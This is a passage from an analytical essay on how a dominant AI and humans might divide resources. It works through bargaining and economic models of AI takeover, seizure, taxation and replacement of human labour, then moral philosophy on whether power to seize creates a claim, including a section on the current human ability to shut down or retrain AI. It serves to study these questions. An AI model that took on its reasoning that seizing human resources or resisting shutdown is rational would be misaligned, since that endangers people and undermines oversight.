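Salib and Goldstein argue that this comparison would favour peace for longer than most people expect. To ignore the losses from a war, an AI would need weapons that were cheap to make, killed people without damaging anything useful, and worked before humans could destroy what they were about to lose. Humans could make this harder by, for example, building a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after a takeover. Losing those chips might be disastrous for an AI but only inconvenient for people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware.

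The other part of the argument is *comparative advantage*, which means giving up less to do a job than someone else would. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but guiding repair robots would take computing power away from finding primes. It may therefore prefer to pay people to do the repairs. The better it gets at finding primes, the more it loses by doing anything else, so it could gain more from hiring people as it becomes more capable.

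This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If the AI is short of chips, it can pay its workers in food and electricity. But if it is short of energy, it has a reason to take over the power stations and leave people without electricity, because it can do more with each unit of energy than they can.

Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would not restrain overwhelmingly powerful AIs, which they exclude from their analysis. They also recognise that rights could help a weaker AI become that powerful by letting it accumulate wealth and buy weapons or computing power. They therefore propose making the rights conditional. For example, an AI that improved itself without human oversight could lose its property. But humans can impose that penalty only while they are strong enough to take the property.

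### Sanctions, rivals, taxes and payment in advance

In the first of Thompson's cases, the AI is weak enough for governments to punish. It would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be caught and punished. Humans will carry out the punishment if they lose less from it than from the theft. If they lose 8 from a theft and 5 from punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they lose 10 from punishing it, the AI steals. No punishment works against a dominant AI, however much humans are willing to lose.

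Next, Thompson supposes that several equally strong AIs each control their own area, and that humans can move part of their production from one area to another. If an AI takes everything, people leave and it gets much less afterwards, so a patient AI takes only part of what people make. But people have a reason to leave only if a rival steals less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. If the rivals were equally greedy, or agreed not to compete, moving would achieve nothing. A united group of AIs would be a single dominant AI in the sense used here.

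In the third case, one AI controls everything and humans cannot leave. It can seize all their output now, after which they have little reason to produce more, or it can tax them and leave enough to keep them working. Suppose seizure brings the AI 10 now and 2 in each later period, while a tax brings in 6 every period. If the AI values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, the tax is at least as good when

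6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 6 ≥ 10 − 8δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the tax is worth 60 and seizure is worth 28. If δ is 0.3, the tax is worth about 8.6 and seizure is worth about 10.9.

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that could double its resources every period by investing them would value 1 unit next period at only half a unit now, even if it expected to live forever, which would put it exactly at the threshold of 0.5. An AI that feared a rival or a shutdown would also have reason to hurry.

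If taxing humans is the AI's better option, they survive on terms that it chooses. Thompson suggests that the AI might promise a fixed tax rate so that people would invest and produce more, and might even provide healthcare and education if these raised output. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, in which a patient owner avoids cruelty that makes enslaved people less productive. People would be safe only to the extent that their work covered the cost of their upkeep.

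In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it doesn't care how productive people will be later. If humans make only what they need to live, the AI has to pay for any extra zinc before they produce it. Suppose trading is worth 5 to the AI, ignoring humans is worth 3, and delivery comes one period after payment. The AI will pay if 5δ ≥ 3, so its discount factor δ must be at least 0.6. Humans deliver because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

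If the AI is patient enough to pay, humans get the highest payoff in the model, although Thompson calls this the bleakest case. Humans do worse under the patient monopolist because Thompson gives them no moves there. If they could refuse to work for a monopolist, they could bargain over the tax too.

Refusing to work has limits, however. Even if nobody refines zinc, the AI can take the mine. It could also try extortion, threatening people with something worse than bare subsistence if they don't work. And people would have to refuse together, since groups that compete for the AI's business would undercut one another, as Mohseni found.

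### Whether an AI would go on needing people

Most of these reasons for restraint assume that human work stays valuable to the AI. The writer Matthew Barnett has been central to an online debate about this assumption, and Goldstein credits an exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai with partly inspiring the work on war described above. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs with goals of their own to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because specialisation makes both sides richer. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes the same case from the study of war, arguing that rational parties with enough information usually find that trade takes fewer resources and is safer than fighting, even if their values differ.

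But Barnett has also written one of the clearest arguments that human work could lose most of its value. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do every job a person can. Adding many such systems is like adding workers. If factories and land don't grow at the same rate, each extra worker adds less output, and wages fall.

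Suppose that labour accounts for 60% of production, machinery for 30% and land for 10%. If labour and machinery both grow a thousandfold on the same land, wages fall by half. A technology that doubled productivity would restore them. Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, but not indefinitely, because even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is far more than the atoms in the observable universe. He estimates about a one in three chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

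Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because it means that people and AIs can both gain by trading but puts no lower limit on what people earn. A dominant AI can also replace its trading partner, an option that the usual examples of trade leave out. Suppose a piece of land can either feed a worker who makes goods worth 3 to the AI or power computers that make goods worth 5. The AI may well trade if the worker's ownership of the land is secure, but if the AI can take the land, it gains 2 by letting the worker starve.

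Replacement also changes the monopolist's choice. In the example, seizure brought in only 2 in each later period because people stopped working. If the AI could use what it seized to produce 7 a period by itself, a tax of 6 would be worse than seizure at every discount factor. A more patient AI would then find seizure more attractive, since it would care more about the later periods in which it got 7 instead of 6.

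Economists disagree about how far wages would fall. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that they would approach the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work. In that model, average wages are higher than before AGI, but labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. The share matters more here than the wage, because an AI that controlled the whole economy would lose only a tiny fraction of its output if everyone stopped working, even if they had been earning a good living.

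People might not have to live on wages, though. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation would make most people much better off even if wages collapsed, because they also earn income from investments. This depends on AIs respecting people's property. According to *AGI and war*, most of the value of production today goes to people, so a war that kills them destroys most of what there is to win. If people instead lived on income from land and data centres, an AI could kill the owners and still have almost everything of value.

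Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, such as by polluting. Humans could try to pay it to stop, but an AI that needed nothing would have little use for the payment, and a dominant AI that did want it could take it.

### Which divisions could enforce themselves

As long as an AI needs people, many different agreements could last. The *folk theorem* is, roughly, that if two parties deal with each other indefinitely and are patient enough, almost any division can be self-enforcing, provided each party gets more than it could guarantee by itself. Each keeps to the division because the other would respond to a breach by ending cooperation.

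Suppose people and AI together produce 1 unit per period. The AI can seize all of it at any time, but output in every later period then falls by a fraction L, because people stop working or the takeover did lasting damage. If the AI's discount factor is δ, it prefers to keep the agreement when its share is at least 1 − δL. Humans can therefore hold a share of at most δL.

| Future output lost after seizure | Largest human share if δ is 0.5 | If δ is 0.9 | If δ is 0.99 |
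|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 72% | 79% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |

The first row uses the monopolist's numbers, a fall from 10 to 2, which is a loss of 80%. With a δ of 0.5, humans can keep at most 40%, which is what a tax of 6 out of 10 leaves them. With a δ of 0.9, they could keep up to 72%. An equal split would then be self-enforcing, provided people really would stop producing if the AI took more than half. But if the AI would lose less than half of future output, an equal split is impossible in this model, no matter how patient the AI is.

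The threat to stop producing is credible in the sense that nobody gains by working harder if the AI will take everything anyway. But stopping would leave both sides worse off than almost any new agreement would, and the AI could offer people 30% to go back to work. If it expected them to accept, it would have less reason to respect the original terms.

In the standard example, a fight immediately and permanently destroys a tenth of the resources, so the AI can secure 0.9 in every period and humans can hold at most 0.1, at any level of patience. If the AI could repair the damage within one period, greater patience would lower this maximum. The AI would give up 0.1 once to have everything afterwards, so with a δ of 0.9 it would leave humans no more than 0.01.

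### Fairness as a way to choose

If any share from 0 to 72% could be self-enforcing, the parties still have to settle on one. Ken Binmore argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) that fairness norms evolved for this purpose. Drivers will keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses without police making them, but they need to know which side that is. Similarly, people learn from a fairness norm which of the many possible agreements to expect from one another. Each person then follows the norm out of self-interest, because everyone else does.

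On this view, fairness can affect the outcome without enforcement, but only by selecting among agreements that are already self-enforcing. If the AI would lose 80% of future output and has a δ of 0.9, a norm of equal shares could decide the outcome. In the standard example, the norm could at most affect how the last tenth is divided. Binmore also argues that norms adapt to power. In his account, people's standards for comparing one person's gains with another's change over long periods, until the outcome they call fair is the one the Nash solution predicts.

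A norm can guide both sides only if both recognise it. Goldstein raises this problem for the conduct of wars, using Schelling's idea of a *focal point*, an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without discussion. Rivers and coastlines have marked the limits of many wars, and armies spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own. An AI may have no territory or civilians, so it may be unclear what equal treatment would require. Goldstein suggests deliberately making the two sides more alike, for instance by giving AIs their own territory in a place like Antarctica. Dividing resources may be easier, because half stands out to any party that can count. But the parties would still have to agree on how many claimants there are, as discussed under fair division.

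*On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) gives a different reason why equal shares are common. Two people can make something worth $1, but either could steal it unfinished and sell it for $0.60. If each expects the other to steal it, they never finish. A norm against stealing can solve this if the penalty for the thief is large enough. The penalty could be punishment by others or the thief's own discomfort.

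The penalty has to make up the difference between $0.60 and the smaller of the two shares. An equal split needs a penalty of $0.10, and a 90 to 10 split needs $0.50, because the person with $0.10 is much more tempted. If larger penalties take more resources for society to maintain, an equal split is the norm that takes the fewest. Other kinds of penalty favour other rules. For example, if people who try to take too much have a fixed chance of being caught and getting nothing, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes the fewest resources to maintain.

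Tatur assumes that both people are equally able to steal. If we apply the same method to the standard example, where the AI can take 0.9 and humans can take nothing, the result reverses. An equal split needs a penalty of 0.4 to restrain the AI, but the AI would follow any division that gives it at least 0.9 without a penalty, so those divisions are the easiest to enforce.

The penalty could also be internal to the AI. If developers could train an AI so that breaking a fair agreement was as bad for it as losing 0.4 of the resources, it would keep an equal split even though nobody could punish it. Fairness would then change which agreements are self-enforcing, as well as picking out one of them.

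### How unequal fallbacks shape norms

The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner have studied how norms of division arise when nobody designs them. In their models, members of two groups repeatedly meet and make demands on a shared resource. Both get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and otherwise each gets a fallback payoff. People gradually copy what has worked for others in their group, until each group settles into a habit. Groups with better fallbacks tend to end up with larger shares, even if nobody intends this.

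For example, suppose people from two groups pair up to divide 10 units, and each asks for 4, 5 or 6. If their demands add up to more than 10, each gets only a fallback. At first, a third of each group makes each demand. Someone with a fallback of 0 does best by asking for 4, which always succeeds, while asking for 5 brings 3.3 on average and asking for 6 brings 2. With a fallback of 3, the best demand is 5, for an average of 4.3. With a fallback of 4.5, it is 6, for an average of 5. If one group has a fallback of 4.5 and the other has a fallback of 0, the first learns to ask for 6 and the second learns to ask for 4. These habits reinforce each other, because anyone who asks for more than their group's usual amount gets only the fallback.

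O'Connor and Bruner also show that learning quickly can be a disadvantage. If modest demands work best at first, the group that adapts faster learns to make them, and the slower group then learns to exploit this. AIs might learn much faster than people, so they could end up with the smaller share if their fallbacks are poor. With good fallbacks, the same speed would help them establish high demands before people adjusted.

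These models fit a world of many AIs and many people better than they fit a single confrontation, because habits need repeated encounters to form. They also require fallbacks low enough to leave the division unsettled. If one group's fallback is above 5, equal division is not a stable habit, because that group's members get more when talks fail than when they accept half. With a fallback of 9, as in the standard example, the stronger group has no reason to ask for less than 9, and habits can form only about how to divide the last unit.

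## Moral arguments about whether power to seize creates a claim

Self-interest may leave a dominant AI with nine tenths of the resources, but that doesn't settle whether the AI would be entitled to them. Philosophers have argued about this kind of case since the 1950s, mostly with people and states in mind. Some think what a party could take by force should count towards what it is owed, while others think a fair settlement has to ignore it.

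### Braithwaite's two musicians

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) asked how two neighbours should divide their playing time. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other. Each man likes it best when he plays alone. Luke's worst evening is one when both play at once, but Matthew would rather have that than silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1:

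| What happens that evening | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 0.22 |
| Matthew plays alone | 0.50 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 0.17 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 0.11 |

Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on 26 evenings out of 43 and Luke on the other 17. He assumed that both men would play if they couldn't agree, and he gave them equal gains over that outcome. To compare the gains, he used a geometrical argument that here amounts to counting one unit on Luke's scale as five sixths of a unit on Matthew's. If Matthew plays on a fraction t of the evenings, Luke gains (5/6)(1 − t/2) and Matthew gains 1/9 + 7t/9. These are equal when t is 26/43.

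Matthew gets the extra evenings because he minds the noise less. If the two would instead sit in silence without a deal, the same calculation gives Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17. Other bargaining rules also give Matthew more when the alternative is noise:

| Rule | Matthew's share of evenings if both would play without a deal | If neither would play |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite's | 60% | 40% |
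| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 64% | 56% |
| Nash's | 93% | 69% |

The threats in this story are extortion threats, meaning that carrying them out would hurt the person who made them. When Luke is playing, Matthew gets 0.11 by joining in and 0.22 by listening, so he would lose by drowning Luke out. Luke would also lose by playing over Matthew. A dominant AI, by contrast, would gain by seizing resources, which makes its case harder to dismiss as mere bullying.

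### Rawls and Barry against threat advantage

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected to Braithwaite's solution by changing the instruments in his example, so that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew then loses nothing when they clash, so by Braithwaite's reasoning it is fair for him to play whenever he likes. Rawls thought something had clearly gone wrong: "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness."

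The drummer resembles a dominant AI much more closely than the trumpeter does, because he drums for his own enjoyment and not to pressure Luke. He is like an AI that could seize everything without any damage. Nash's rule would leave humans with nothing against such an AI.

Rawls accepted game theory as mathematics and as an account of how amoral egoists might behave. He objected to starting from a particular dispute, with everyone's strengths already known, and calling the result fair. In his procedure, people first agree on principles for judging complaints. Those principles will also bind them in future disputes they can't foresee, so nobody can tailor them to their own position. They choose as if an enemy would assign each of them a place in society. Rawls thought they would begin with equality and allow an inequality only if everyone could expect to gain from it.

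Both sides do better with the 95 to 5 split than with a fight. But humans get 0.45 less than they would from an equal split and receive nothing in return, so the split fails Rawls's test. If a larger share led the AI to produce more, so that the total rose from 1 to 2, a 70 to 30 split would give humans 0.6. That is more than the 0.5 they would get from an equal split of the original total, so Rawls could accept the inequality.

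Rawls still held this view in his later work. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls as saying that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political theorist Brian Barry used Braithwaite's musicians to introduce two ways of thinking about justice. In *justice as mutual advantage*, just rules are those that benefit everyone compared with having no agreement. In *justice as impartiality*, they are those that people can defend to one another without relying on their bargaining power. According to Weale's *Brian Michael Barry* (2010), Barry's main complaint about mutual advantage was that the strong can turn an initial advantage into better terms.

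Barry's own test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In this test, people know their actual circumstances and want to find rules that others with the same desire could accept, and anyone can veto a rule that they could reasonably reject. According to Weale, Barry expected people to veto arrangements that leave somebody in absolute deprivation, leave somebody too far behind the others, or prevent governments from taxing people to pay for public goods. Humans with a 5% share could at least argue that they were too far behind, even if AI had made that share large enough for everyone to live well.

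Barry's test doesn't automatically give the AI half, because Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, lists the moral equality of human beings among Barry's starting assumptions, and an AI isn't a human being. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue from Rawls's later work that an AI could count as a person if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, even if it couldn't feel anything. They don't think current systems meet this standard. If a dominant AI didn't meet it either, Rawls's theory would give it no claim to a citizen's share, however much it could take.

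### The case for counting threats

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that without a common power there is no law, and without law nothing can be unjust. He also thought that agreements without force behind them protect nobody. If he was right, an AI that seized everything would not be acting unjustly, because no authority would stand over both it and humans.

Hobbes's argument for peace applied to everyone, but it depended on people being roughly equal. He thought that differences in strength and intelligence were too small for anyone to claim a benefit that others couldn't also claim. He considered the case without this equality when he discussed God's right to rule, which he derived from God's irresistible power. He added that a person with such power would have had no reason to give up ruling others. He would presumably have said the same about a dominant AI.

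The economist James Buchanan built a theory of government from a similar starting point in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). In a world without law, people put effort into producing, stealing and guarding goods until nobody gains by changing what they do. Buchanan called the resulting holdings the *natural distribution*. Stealing and guarding are wasteful, so everyone can gain from a contract to disarm, and then from agreeing on rights and a state to protect them. According to Econlib's summary, the contract needs only unanimous agreement, with no appeal to natural law.

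In the standard example, the natural distribution gives the AI 0.9 and humans nothing, and a disarmament contract divides the remaining 0.1. Buchanan acknowledged that if some people were much stronger than others, such a contract might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong and keeping a little more than they could have kept without a deal.

The argument behind this tradition starts from the premise that morality should give everyone who follows it a reason to do so. A party that would get less from an agreement than from refusing has no reason to agree, so just terms must give each party at least its fallback, which for a dominant AI is 0.9.

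The second step is true only if self-interest is the sole kind of reason. An AI that also cared about fairness, keeping its word or human welfare could have a reason to accept less. Even if the AI has no such concerns, the argument establishes only what it would accept, not what humans owe it. Suppose a burglar could empty a warehouse but would break a tenth of the goods on the way out. The burglar has no reason to settle for less than 90% of the stock. An owner who can't call the police might be wise to hand that much over, but few people would say the owner owed it.

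Hobbes could answer that we think this way about burglars because we live under laws that make burglary wrong. The disagreement is therefore about whether an act can be wrong without a common power to make laws, and bargaining theory can't settle that.

Buchanan's approach has a practical advantage when the parties share no moral ideas. Humans and an AI might never agree about what is fair, but each could see that a contract was better than a fight. Humans who insisted on half because half was just could lose everything. But a defender of equal shares can consistently say both that humans should take 0.05 if they can get nothing better and that the AI wrongs them by offering so little.

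### Gauthier's limit on the starting point

David Gauthier agreed with Hobbes that morality has to benefit everyone who follows it, but he rejected Hobbes's starting point. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the first two works to build a complete moral theory on game theory. Gauthier added a condition on bargaining called the *proviso*. Roughly, people may not improve their own position through dealings that make someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. Any gains they make this way don't count when the bargaining starts.

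Suppose humans had all the resources, worth 1, before they built an AI that could seize everything but has taken nothing. Seizure would raise the AI's payoff from 0 to 0.9 by lowering the humans' from 1 to 0, so the proviso rules it out. The starting point is therefore 1 for humans and 0 for the AI. If the total can't grow, there is nothing to bargain over, and humans keep everything.

If the AI could double the resources from 1 to 2 by working with humans, they would have a surplus of 1 to divide. For two parties, Gauthier's rule gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so humans would get 1.5 and the AI 0.5. The AI earns its share by contributing to the surplus, and its weapons don't affect the amount.

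Striking first wouldn't help the AI either. If it took half the resources and then proposed a deal from there, the proviso would still set the starting point at 1 and 0. Under Buchanan's theory, by contrast, an AI might gain from building up its forces before the talks.

Gauthier takes a middle position by keeping the idea of mutual advantage while excluding coercion. When resources are fixed, however, his theory gives humans the largest share, at 1, compared with 0.5 from an equal split and 0.05 from a bargain based on seizure. His theory protects what people already have, so it favors early owners much more than do fair-division theorists who treat the resources as common property.

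His answer also depends on where the resources came from. If the AI mined an asteroid that humans would never have reached, it would make nobody worse off and could keep the metal. If humans would have reached the asteroid fifty years later, we would need to know how their lives would have gone without the AI, and humans and the AI would probably disagree about that.

Another difficulty is that humans made the AI. Without them it would have nothing, so almost anything they did to it would leave it no worse off by this measure. The same reasoning would let parents take whatever their adult children earned. Most people would reject that, so a theory for humans and AI needs a different starting point when one party created the other.

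Gauthier used a story about masters and slaves to explain why a powerful party should accept the proviso. The masters spend a lot on guards and whips, so they offer to stop using force if the slaves keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain from the deal. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, because only the threat of force made the terms attractive. Gauthier concluded that coercion is a poor basis for agreements that people are supposed to keep willingly.

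That argument works against masters who can't easily bring the guards back. A dominant AI could disarm today and still seize everything tomorrow, so humans would go on honouring a bad deal. The story gives such an AI a reason to accept the proviso only if it wants human cooperation that it can't get by force.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Gauthier for the suggestion that an agreement may be fair if all stakeholders benefit relative to "an originally fair bargaining position" and some symmetry conditions are met. The word "originally" rules out a position that one party has just created by force, but it leaves open which earlier position was fair.

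### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Their position is very close to humanity's under a dominant AI. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no property we were obliged to respect.

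Hume was thinking of humans as the stronger side. If we put an AI in that position, humans become the creatures who have no rights and can rely only on the compassion and kindness of the strong for "gentle usage". The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that Hume describes these relations in social terms, such as command and obedience, but denies that they amount to a society, because society requires a degree of equality.

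Humans could get more from gentle usage than from a bargain. A kind AI might give them 0.3 of the resources, six times what they would get from Nash's rule. But if it later changed its mind, their only grounds for complaint would be that it had become less kind. Mohseni lists the AI's care for humans as one of three common reasons for hoping that humans and far more capable AI can remain partners, and it is the only one that would apply to Hume's creatures.

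Hume's description doesn't quite match the standard example, because his creatures can't do any damage. They are like humans who face an AI that could seize everything at no loss. In the standard example, the fight destroys a tenth of the resources. If that happens because humans resist, then humans can make their resentment felt a little, and bargaining theorists would turn that ability into a share of between 0.05 and 0.1.

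Rawls's theory has a similar gap. In 1958 he assumed that people were equal enough in power that nobody could dominate the others. He later included this among the *circumstances of justice*, the conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that even AI of roughly human ability could upset these conditions, because it could copy itself with few resources, last indefinitely, and run on energy and computing power instead of food. They cite Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in a city, and ask whether the same might be true of artificial persons.

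One reply is that rough equality explains why self-interested people would want rules of justice, but not who can have a claim. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar base a person's standing on a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and humans would still have both after losing all their power. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also accept that the usual argument for agreeing to fair terms might fail for agents who don't need to cooperate.

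Rawls suggested another reply. He thought that recognising others as persons partly consists in accepting duties of fair play towards them. Someone who never accepted such duties would treat others as "complicated objects involved in a complicated activity". By this standard, an AI that dealt with humans only as obstacles or tools would be mistaken about what humans are, and more power would not correct the mistake.

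Barry objected that mutual-advantage theories of justice seem to let us ruin the planet for future generations, because those generations can't benefit or harm us. Many people think ruining it would be unjust as well as unkind. If they are right, a party can have claims of justice without power, and Hume's conclusion about the weak creatures must be wrong.

A follower of Hume could answer that the duty of humanity is a serious one and is enough to protect both future people and the weak creatures. Whether we call it justice would then matter less than how demanding it is. But the label makes a practical difference, because someone who receives a third as a gift can't complain that it is too little, as they could if they were owed half.

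One of Hume's own examples gives a reason for caution. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine that they owed Native Americans no justice, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Powerful parties have an interest in believing that the weak fall outside justice, and an AI could make the same mistake about humans.

### Roemer on what bargaining theory leaves out

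The economist John Roemer argued against deriving justice from bargaining theory in *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986). He said a theory of justice needs information that bargaining solutions ignore, such as who made the goods, who needs them and what rights people have.

For example, Nash's rule gave humans 33% of the resources when they had square-root utility and neither side could seize anything. Their utility might have that shape because they need the first few units to survive, or because they are comfortable but dislike taking risks. The rule gives them 33% in either case. Most people would think that needing resources to survive is a reason to give humans more, and that disliking risk is no reason to give them less.

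The standard example also leaves out who built what and who arrived first. If the AI could seize 0.9, humans get 0.05 whether they built everything and the AI arrived last week or the other way around.

Nash's symmetry axiom can require equal payoffs even if one side is starving or has done all the work, so it is reasonable only if we have already decided that such facts don't matter.

The best reply is to put the missing information into the threat point. If humans built everything, the threat point could be 1 for humans and 0 for the AI. If the AI built everything, it could be 0 for humans and 1 for the AI. If the two sides found the resources together, it could be 0 for both. Nash's rule then gives humans 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively, although the feasible divisions are the same each time. Gauthier uses bargaining theory in this way, with the proviso supplying the moral information.

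This makes Nash's formula compatible with justice, but the result now depends almost entirely on the starting point, which the formula doesn't supply. Roemer could accept the reply and still say that bargaining theory is not a theory of justice, because it would only finish the calculation after someone else had worked out the rights.

Another defence is that leaving out information can help people reach agreement. Humans and an AI might never agree on who deserved what, but they could at least measure how much a fight would destroy. Rawls also deliberately leaves out some information. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of one person who wants a nature reserve and another who wants a golf course just as strongly. A government that ranked their desires would be taking sides between their ways of life, so Rawls compares people's rights and resources, not the satisfaction they get from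 them.

Rawls's approach has an advantage when one party is an AI, because it doesn't require comparing the AI's satisfaction with ours, which nobody knows how to do. It still tracks who has what and whether the worse-off gain from an inequality. A theorist who starts from what each side could seize keeps information about military strength and discards information about need, and a wish for simplicity doesn't explain that choice.

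### Duties that nobody enforces

Most of the arguments against threat advantage concern what an AI ought to do, but none would make it do so. Some philosophers think this is a serious defect. Barry said that a theory of justice must answer three questions: why people would behave justly, what makes rules just, and how the two answers fit together. He thought mutual advantage failed on the third, because people who join an agreement purely for their own benefit will also break it whenever they can get away with it.

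Gauthier replied that self-interest gives people a reason to keep their agreements, because others prefer to deal with someone trustworthy, and the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Hobbes had given a similar answer to a character he called the Foole, who recommends breaking a promise once the other side has kept its own. Hobbes warned that nobody would knowingly accept such a person as an ally. Both answers assume that the promise-breaker needs other people, so a dominant AI that needed no allies could follow the Foole's advice and lose nothing.

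Jonathan Wolff, another of Barry's critics, asked why a theory of justice has to address motives at all. Cross defends Barry on the grounds that justice is supposed to overcome self-interest. But Barry never required a theory of justice to motivate everyone. He dismissed as absurd the demand that justice should "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and force them to behave well. His theory requires only that people can really have a desire to live by rules that others could freely accept.

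Whether the AI ought to leave humans half of the resources is a separate question from whether it has any motive to do so. In the standard example, the AI has no motive because it cares only about its own payoff, but that doesn't settle whether it ought to share. A guard who is alone with a helpless prisoner, and certain never to be caught, still has a duty not to beat him. If the guard feels no pity, the prisoner is in more danger, but the guard has the same duty.

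Hobbes would disagree about the guard if there were no common power over both men. Bernard Williams and some other more recent philosophers have argued that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with something they already care about. On that view, an AI that cared only about resources would have no reason to leave humans half. We could still call it ruthless or dangerous, but we couldn't accuse it of reasoning badly.

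Rawls thought that a practice can be unfair even when the weaker party has no choice about taking part. People can always ask which principles they would accept if they were similarly placed, he thought, even about slavery, where one side can't leave. The lack of choice makes it more urgent to change an unfair practice. He added that when a weaker party has to accept terms that the stronger would admit are unjust, both know it, and this affects the relations between them.

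A duty that a dominant AI would ignore can still matter to the people who build it, because they decide what to train it to care about before it can overpower anyone. If the AI ought to leave humans half, its builders have a reason to try to give it the motive that Barry described, but if Hobbes was right, they have only their own safety to consider. Barry's critics would add that argument alone can't produce such a motive. Cross reports Matt Matravers's objection that justice as impartiality rests on a prior commitment to equality, and Barry agreed that his theory is about what follows if people accept that commitment.

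### Reversing the positions

Humans can currently shut down AI systems or retrain them to have different goals, so the principle that power creates a claim has consequences today. Suppose these systems have goals of their own, humans would be sure to win a conflict with them, and shutting them down would destroy a tenth of the resources. This is the standard example with the roles swapped, so Nash's rule gives humans 0.95 and the AI 0.05.

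Anyone who thinks humans' greater strength makes this division just must also accept the opposite division if the AI becomes stronger. By the same reasoning, someone who says that a future AI's weapons give it no claim against us can't defend our present control over AI by pointing to the off-switch. Rawls noticed the same thing about the musicians, since Luke would have the threat advantage if he minded the noise less than Matthew did.

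Buchanan's approach allows someone to accept both results, since each contract starts from the natural distribution at the time. But that person then has no complaint about the later division beyond wishing that humans had won. They also have to say that the just division came to favor the other side once that side had the weapons, although nobody had come to need or deserve anything different.

Humans can reject both results without handing over half of everything to today's AI, because they can base their control on something other than power. They might argue that current systems are not persons, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar believe, or that humans made the resources and the AI hasn't contributed enough to earn a share. They might also say that shutting down an AI of uncertain reliability is self-defence. None of these reasons depends on who would win a fight, so a later AI couldn't use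 them just because it had become stronger.

These reasons must also hold when the positions are reversed. If humans may keep everything because they made it, then an AI that made most of a future economy could claim most of that economy. If humans may shut down a dangerous AI in self-defence, an AI that was a person could defend itself against dangerous humans. And if humans deny that an AI is a person because its mind is unlike theirs, an AI could say the same about humans. A sense of justice and a conception of the good are safer grounds for humans, who would still have both in the weaker position, but humans would then have to recognise an AI that had both.

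The appeal of an equal split also depends on how much each side knows about its future. Suppose each side will be dominant for one of two equal periods. Under the threat-based rule, it gets a share of 0.95 when dominant and 0.05 when not, which averages 0.5, the same as under an equal split. If its utility is the square root of its share, its average utility is about 0.60 under the threat-based rule and 0.71 under the equal split, so it would prefer to share equally in both periods.

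An AI that expected to be dominant for much longer than humans had been would prefer the threat-based rule if it cared only about its own share. Rawls's procedure prevents it from using that knowledge to choose the principles. So the reversal has moral force for a party willing to judge both periods by one rule, but it gives an AI no selfish reason to do so.

Some people expect the positions never to reverse. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that AI will remain subservient however intelligent it becomes, because humans set its goals. If LeCun is right, humans will never have to live under the principle they apply to AI. That would make the principle safer for them to adopt but no fairer, just as Matthew's claim to extra evenings would be no stronger if he were sure he would never come to hate the noise.

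## Laboratory experiments on sharing and unequal power

Philosophers disagree about how much a party that could take everything should leave for others, and economists have tested how much people in that position do leave, in experiments where students divide about $10. Many of the students leave something even when nobody can stop them from keeping it all. How much they leave depends on whether they can also take money from the other person, whether anyone earned the money, and what the other person can do in response.

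### Dictators who could keep everything

In the *dictator game*, one person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled many such experiments and found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the money. If a dominant AI treated humans the way an average dictator treats a stranger, humans would get 0.28 of the standard resources, more than five times what they get from Nash's rule.

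People vary widely around the average, though. In typical experiments, about a third of dictators give nothing and about a fifth give half. A united group of AIs would make a single decision, not hundreds that average out, and that decision might be a selfish one.

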